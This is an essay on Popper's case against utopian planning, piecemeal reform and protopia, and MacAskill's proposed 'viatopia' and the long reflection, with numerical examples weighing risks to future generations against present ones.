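Popper argued that no scientific method can choose between ultimate ends. Argument may help, but it can't settle the matter with someone who loves violence or refuses to listen. Disagreements between people with different blueprints for society will therefore resemble religious disputes. Since building the planned society takes a long time and needs a constant aim, the planners will have to win over their rivals or crush them.

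The last step doesn't hold for politics in general, because people with different ends often compromise or take turns in government. It is more convincing for plans that succeed only if everyone follows them for generations. Suppose there is a 20% chance in each generation that people will change their minds about the ideal society. The chance that a plan keeps its original aim for four generations is then $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If the aim changes, the work already done may have moved society away from the new one. Popper thought planners could prevent such a change only by using propaganda and suppressing criticism.

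He also objected to sacrificing people now for an ideal that may never exist. He wrote that every generation is transient, so a principle that sacrifices this one for the next would also sacrifice the next for the one after it. He denied that a larger number of future generations makes the argument stronger, which puts him at odds with longtermists who start from the number of future lives. His position may still allow some burdens to be borne for later people, since he accepted duties to the next generation as well as this one, but it rules out treating anyone's misery as merely a means to lasting happiness later.

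Popper's other main objection is that we learn most by altering one institution at a time. He makes it in a 1940 lecture, which *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints as a warning to programmers who want to start over from scratch. If a government changes ten institutions at once and life gets worse, any of 1,023 combinations of them could be responsible. Rebuilding a whole society also causes so much inconvenience that planners must learn to ignore complaints, including those from which they could have found out what was going wrong.

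Popper made much the same case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he wrote that we "cannot possess" the knowledge that such planning requires. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, points out that Popper's reason, our lack of experience, shows only that nobody had the knowledge yet. Alexander thinks the Soviet Union later provided better evidence. Its planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make based on predicted deaths, so if the plan said 1,000 and only 800 people died, the funeral directors still had to make all 1,000. Planners also judged factories by how much raw material they used, which led to bigger sofas and to chandeliers so heavy that they risked pulling out of the ceiling.

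These failures support Popper's doubts about detailed central planning. They are weaker evidence about whether a society could pursue a broad long-term aim while leaving the details to markets and local governments.

### Piecemeal reform and protopia

Popper proposed piecemeal reform instead, which means finding the worst evils in society and fighting them directly, for example by building hospitals against disease or guaranteeing a minimum income against poverty. He argued that people can agree about such evils more easily than about an ideal, because those who suffer can describe what is wrong, and that a reform of a single institution is easier to reverse. Popper accepted that engineers design whole factories in advance, but answered that they can do so only because they have already made many small mistakes.

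In practice it can be hard to tell which reforms are piecemeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper*, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works, though they now look like a standard example of utopian planning.

The writer Kevin Kelly calls a similar outlook protopia. *Protopia*, in The Technium, describes it as a state that is better today than yesterday, perhaps only slightly. It argues that protopia is much harder to picture than utopia because new technology creates roughly as many problems as benefits. Big Think reports his view that protopia is "a direction, not a destiny", and that improvements of 1% a year would be very noticeable over time. At that rate, the total would double in about 70 years. Unlike Popper, Kelly is partly making a forecast, since he thinks this is where we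 are going, so someone could accept Popper's method without sharing Kelly's optimism.

Alexander argues that relying on small improvements can leave a society stuck. Suppose its present condition is worth 10. Changing only its tax system would lower this to 8, and changing only its welfare system would lower it to 7, but changing both would raise it to 15. A reformer who makes one change at a time, and only if it helps immediately, will never reach 15. Alexander therefore recommends tackling connected problems together without trying to rebuild everything, and gives Roosevelt's New Deal and the Attlee government's reforms in Britain as examples.

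This is a good objection to making only one change at a time, but the reformer has to know that the better condition exists. If making both changes has an even chance of producing 15 or 4, the average is 9.5, and making neither change is better. So Alexander's approach still requires some of the knowledge that Popper thought we usually lack.

Trial and error has another limit that matters more for endpoints. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* that it doesn't work for existential risks, because nobody can learn from an extinction. In 1947 Popper feared that the new weapons might destroy civilisation, and he supported an international court and police force to prevent aggression. Piecemeal reformers can therefore respond to a catastrophe they foresee, but they can't wait to see whether their response worked before improving it.

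### An intermediate target

MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) proposes aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate state in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He tries to avoid both a blueprint for the final society and a purely short-term approach. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, about a world shared with trillions of AI beings, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." He compares us to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

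He rejects utopianism because earlier generations' ideal societies often look terrible to their descendants, and ours probably would too. He thinks protopianism is weak because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and solving the most urgent ones separately gives us no way to rank them. For example, we might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

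To describe viatopia, MacAskill adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. Some things similarly benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions that help a society steer: the society keeps many futures possible, encourages people to reflect on their values, lets better arguments win, makes decisions that help people realise what they value, and is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

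His exact definition is more demanding. Let $V^*$ be the value of a "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge today. A society *S* is a viatopia if

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S]\ge \tfrac{1}{2}V^*.$$

The table applies this to some invented societies, with $V^*$ set at 100 and extinction at 0.

| Prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
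|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach 45 | 45 | No |
| 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 0 | 54 | Yes |
| 55% chance of 100, 45% chance of extinction | 55 | Yes |
| 70% chance of 100, 30% chance of −100 | 40 | No |

A society with a 45% chance of extinction can qualify as a viatopia, which is odd because a very low risk of catastrophe is on the list of goods. For people who don't think we can put numbers on value, MacAskill offers another definition, under which a viatopia has a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The risky society in the table would not meet this definition, which seems closer to what most people would mean by "on track".

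### Can we tell whether a society is on track?

Under either definition, we can't fill in a row of the table without knowing something about which endpoints are good and how likely the society is to reach each one. This makes it hard to avoid describing the best endpoint, as MacAskill hoped to do. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) reports his view that the best future is probably a very narrow target. If so, a rich, peaceful society could easily miss it. We also judge the society only by the futures we have thought of, so our unawareness of others is a problem here too.

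David Mathers, replying to the essay, asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than utopia. One answer is that we can sometimes compare two conditions without ranking every endpoint. For example, people with very different ideals can agree to prevent a nuclear war if they all expect it to make their own ideal less likely. Similarly, the traveller can choose high ground without ranking every destination. But we know that high ground gives a good view because people have climbed hills before, whereas nobody has seen a society pass safely through the development of superintelligence.

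The goods on the list also conflict. Better technology can make catastrophe more likely, and strong protection for existing institutions can rule out other futures. Even a low risk of extinction isn't useful for every aim, since someone who cared only about preventing suffering might not count extinction as a loss. To decide how much of one good to give up for another, we have to consider where each choice leads.

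Another commenter, Simon, noted that protopians would probably pursue the same goods, and asked when the two views would recommend different actions. They could differ over AI, MacAskill's own example. Suppose delaying AI by ten years would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 but also delay cures that would have saved 20 million people. With about 8 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 800,000 of them in expectation, so someone concerned with the most urgent suffering would not delay. But if civilisation could otherwise last a million years, ten years is only one part in 100,000 of its future. Someone who wanted to protect that future and expected it to be good would accept the delay.

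Many people with different ideals could agree on that answer, so aiming for viatopia can guide decisions without a blueprint. But Popper would object to letting 20 million people die for the sake of distant generations. If the delay instead reduced the risk by five percentage points, it would save 400 million living people in expectation and be justified on both views.

Simon also suggested that competitive markets, with taxes to correct their failures, might be a good route to viatopia. Ord replied that markets can be efficient even if one person does wonderfully and eight billion are miserable, and Simon agreed that redistribution was important. We recognise that allowing this outcome is a fault in the process because we already know the outcome is bad.

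A deeper difficulty with letting better arguments win, raised by Wei Dai, is that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks we may need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough that everyone accepts it. This is close to Popper's problem with ultimate ends, but it concerns the method for choosing them. Popper admitted that he couldn't prove that people should be reasonable, and called his commitment to reason an irrational faith. Still, people who disagree about the purpose of life often accept the same courts and elections, so agreeing on a method may be easier than agreeing on ends, even if agreement is never complete.

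### Protecting a period of reflection

The best-known proposal for such an intermediate state is the *long reflection*, the centuries of thought about values that MacAskill recommended in his book. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then reflect, and only then take irreversible steps such as settling space. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a Global Priorities Institute research agenda that suggests the period could last perhaps tens of thousands of years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible version of viatopia. He thinks superintelligence might do the thinking quickly enough that the period need not be long.

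Making humanity safe and keeping its options open may not be separate stages, because each can come at the expense of the other, as EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes. For example, a worldwide ban on dangerous research might reduce the risk of extinction but create an authority that nobody could later remove.

Hanson develops this worry in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Many small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require much more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord had hoped that a minimal set of binding international rules would be enough to make humanity safe, but Hanson thinks the reflection itself would need something that deserved the name "world government".

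He also thinks the reflection might never end. People would grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it. If 20 groups must all agree, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all agree is only about 12%. Repeated votes would almost certainly end the reflection eventually, unless the chance of agreement shrank quickly enough, as in Bostrom's cycles of collapse. Each century of stability could have that effect by making people less willing to leave, so that a society meant as an intermediate state became the endpoint.

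In the discussion of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one person replied that a society could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another participant answered that reversibility depends on the resources and coordination required, and that if we ignore those, perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible. This is a serious problem for the first reply, because a rule that forbids only extinction would hardly protect reflection, while a stricter rule needs somebody with the power to decide which changes are too hard to reverse.

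Others argued that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction or a future in which competition destroys what we value. That may be true, but it would only justify accepting Hanson's risk without showing that the risk is small. A more modest suggestion was to pause the most powerful AI for a few decades while other progress continued. This would need less control than freezing society for centuries and give people less time to get used to it.

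MacAskill had acknowledged part of the problem in his book. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes his "lock-in paradox", which is that we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His later remarks in Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, suggest how he might limit the danger. He compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a process for making decisions and left room for experiments. He also wants power spread widely, because any one ruler probably has mistaken values and is less likely to improve them without equals who push back.

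He thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than a single country, because its members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each of five countries had an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least three would is about 0.9%. But the chances wouldn't be independent if the same AI systems made it easier to seize power everywhere. A coalition also makes it harder for one ruler to impose their values, but giving every member a veto would make Hanson's other danger worse, because any member could prevent the reflection from ending.

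The American example also shows how difficult it is to fix a process without fixing outcomes. The Constitution allows amendments, but 13 of the 50 states can block one. Its original text prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause until then.
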